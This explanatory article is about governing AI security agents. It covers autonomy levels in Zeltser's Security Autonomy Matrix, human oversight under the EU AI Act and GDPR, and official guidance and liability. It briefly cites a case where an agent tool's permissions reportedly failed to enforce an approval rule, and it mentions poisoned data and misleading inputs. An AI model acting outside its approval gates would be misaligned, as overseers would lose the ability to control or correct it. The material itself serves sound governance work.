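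Security staff seem to favor caution. Most participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security practitioners, wanted to keep a person involved, and only a minority would trust language models to decide alone. They worried more about relying too heavily on a model than about the model making things up. The study explains that a missed attack does far more harm than a false positive, which an analyst can discard. That is true of an alert, but if a false positive has already disconnected a hospital ward, discarding it doesn't undo the disruption.

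The two sides often mean different things by human control. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* distinguishes "in the loop", where a person approves each action, from "on the loop", where a person supervises and can override the system. Splunk, which sells security software, favours "on the loop", with people authorising responses in advance. A supervisor doesn't delay the first block, but can intervene only after noticing that something is wrong.

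### The Security Autonomy Matrix

An organisation can give each security agent a different level of authority. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Lenny Zeltser, August 2026) offers a table for recording these levels. Zeltser, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites a SANS survey in which 39% of organisations used generative AI for security informally, with no policy.

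The matrix has one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Leaders set the level of autonomy separately for each kind of action, and a summary published by SANS lists five: read, write, send, spend and delete. There are also five levels:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
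- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts and a person audits the results.

The largest step is from Supervised to Conditional, the first level at which the AI can act without approval. Each row also names a person who answers for the AI's actions, and the permission expires on a set date. An agent can gain autonomy through a good record and lose it through mistakes. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails might lose its autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter.

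A company might fill in three rows as follows. The first develops Zeltser's example, and the other two apply the method to network enforcement.

| Workflow | Autonomy | Accountable person | Gate | Residual risk | Reevaluation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove phishing emails | Read and quarantine: Conditional. Delete: Supervised | Email security manager | Analyst approves deletions and can restore quarantined mail | A real message arrives late; quarantine keeps it for 30 days | Two legitimate messages removed in a quarter, a new model, or 31 March 2027 |
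| Isolate infected devices | Laptops: Conditional, up to 20 an hour. Servers: Supervised | Head of security operations | Duty analyst approves server isolation and can release laptops | An employee can't work; isolation ends after an hour | Three wrong isolations in a month, a new model, or 28 February 2027 |
| Change firewall rules | Block one address for 30 minutes: Conditional. Permanent rule: Supervised | Network manager | Engineer approves permanent rules and can lift any block | A shared address cuts off an office; the block expires | Any outage from a block, a new model, or 31 January 2027 |

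The five kinds of action are rather broad for a network. Isolating a laptop and isolating a payroll server would both count as "write", so the sample rows also divide actions by asset. The matrix leaves the hardest judgement to the organisation, which must decide how good a track record must be to justify more autonomy.

A row has no effect until the software enforces it. In the Kiro case at Amazon, for example, the tool's permissions reportedly didn't enforce the approval rule. Zeltser therefore wants permission settings to enforce each row, or a manual check where the software can't.

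### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, such as internet exchange points, cloud services and public communications networks. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure from physical harm, or protect people's health, safety or property, such as fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre.

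The same recital says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a model that only blocks malicious traffic probably isn't one. A system that also controls a data centre's cooling might count, because its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. Recitals guide how courts read the Act but can't override its articles.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but it makes an exception for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

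Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the category that covers critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under other EU safety laws.

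The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, can cover an account block. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A permanent ban from an account that someone needs to earn a living may well qualify, but a request for a second login factor is very unlikely to.

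In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. An approval step in which staff accept everything may therefore give a company no legal protection. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's risk score could be an automated decision if a customer blocks people largely because of it.

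Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human review after the system blocks someone can meet that requirement, so the company doesn't necessarily need human approval beforehand.

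### Official advice on agents and infrastructure

Government security agencies give advice that goes further than these laws. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical processes such as power generation. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to have a safe fallback when the AI fails. They also warn against using language models for those decisions.

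In May 2026, US, Australian and other agencies followed with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, restrict their access and require human approval for high-impact actions. Neither document is binding, and both leave organisations to decide which network changes are serious enough to need approval.

### Who answers for a wrong block

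Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for doing so lawfully. It can't pass that responsibility to a model or to the analyst who approved the action. A person harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, but a mistaken block isn't automatically a breach.

Claims against the vendor are harder. A new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses. A shop that lost a day's sales to a faulty bot filter would therefore have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

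Trent (2026) argues in *Don't Anoint the Agents* that companies are giving agents authority faster than they are deciding who is accountable for the agents' mistakes. At the university's centre, accountability was clear because the analyst who closed a ticket signed the report. Holding the analyst accountable is fair when the analyst has time to check the evidence and is free to refuse. If an analyst has ten seconds per request and a queue of 200, the manager who set up that queue should be accountable for the wrong blocks.
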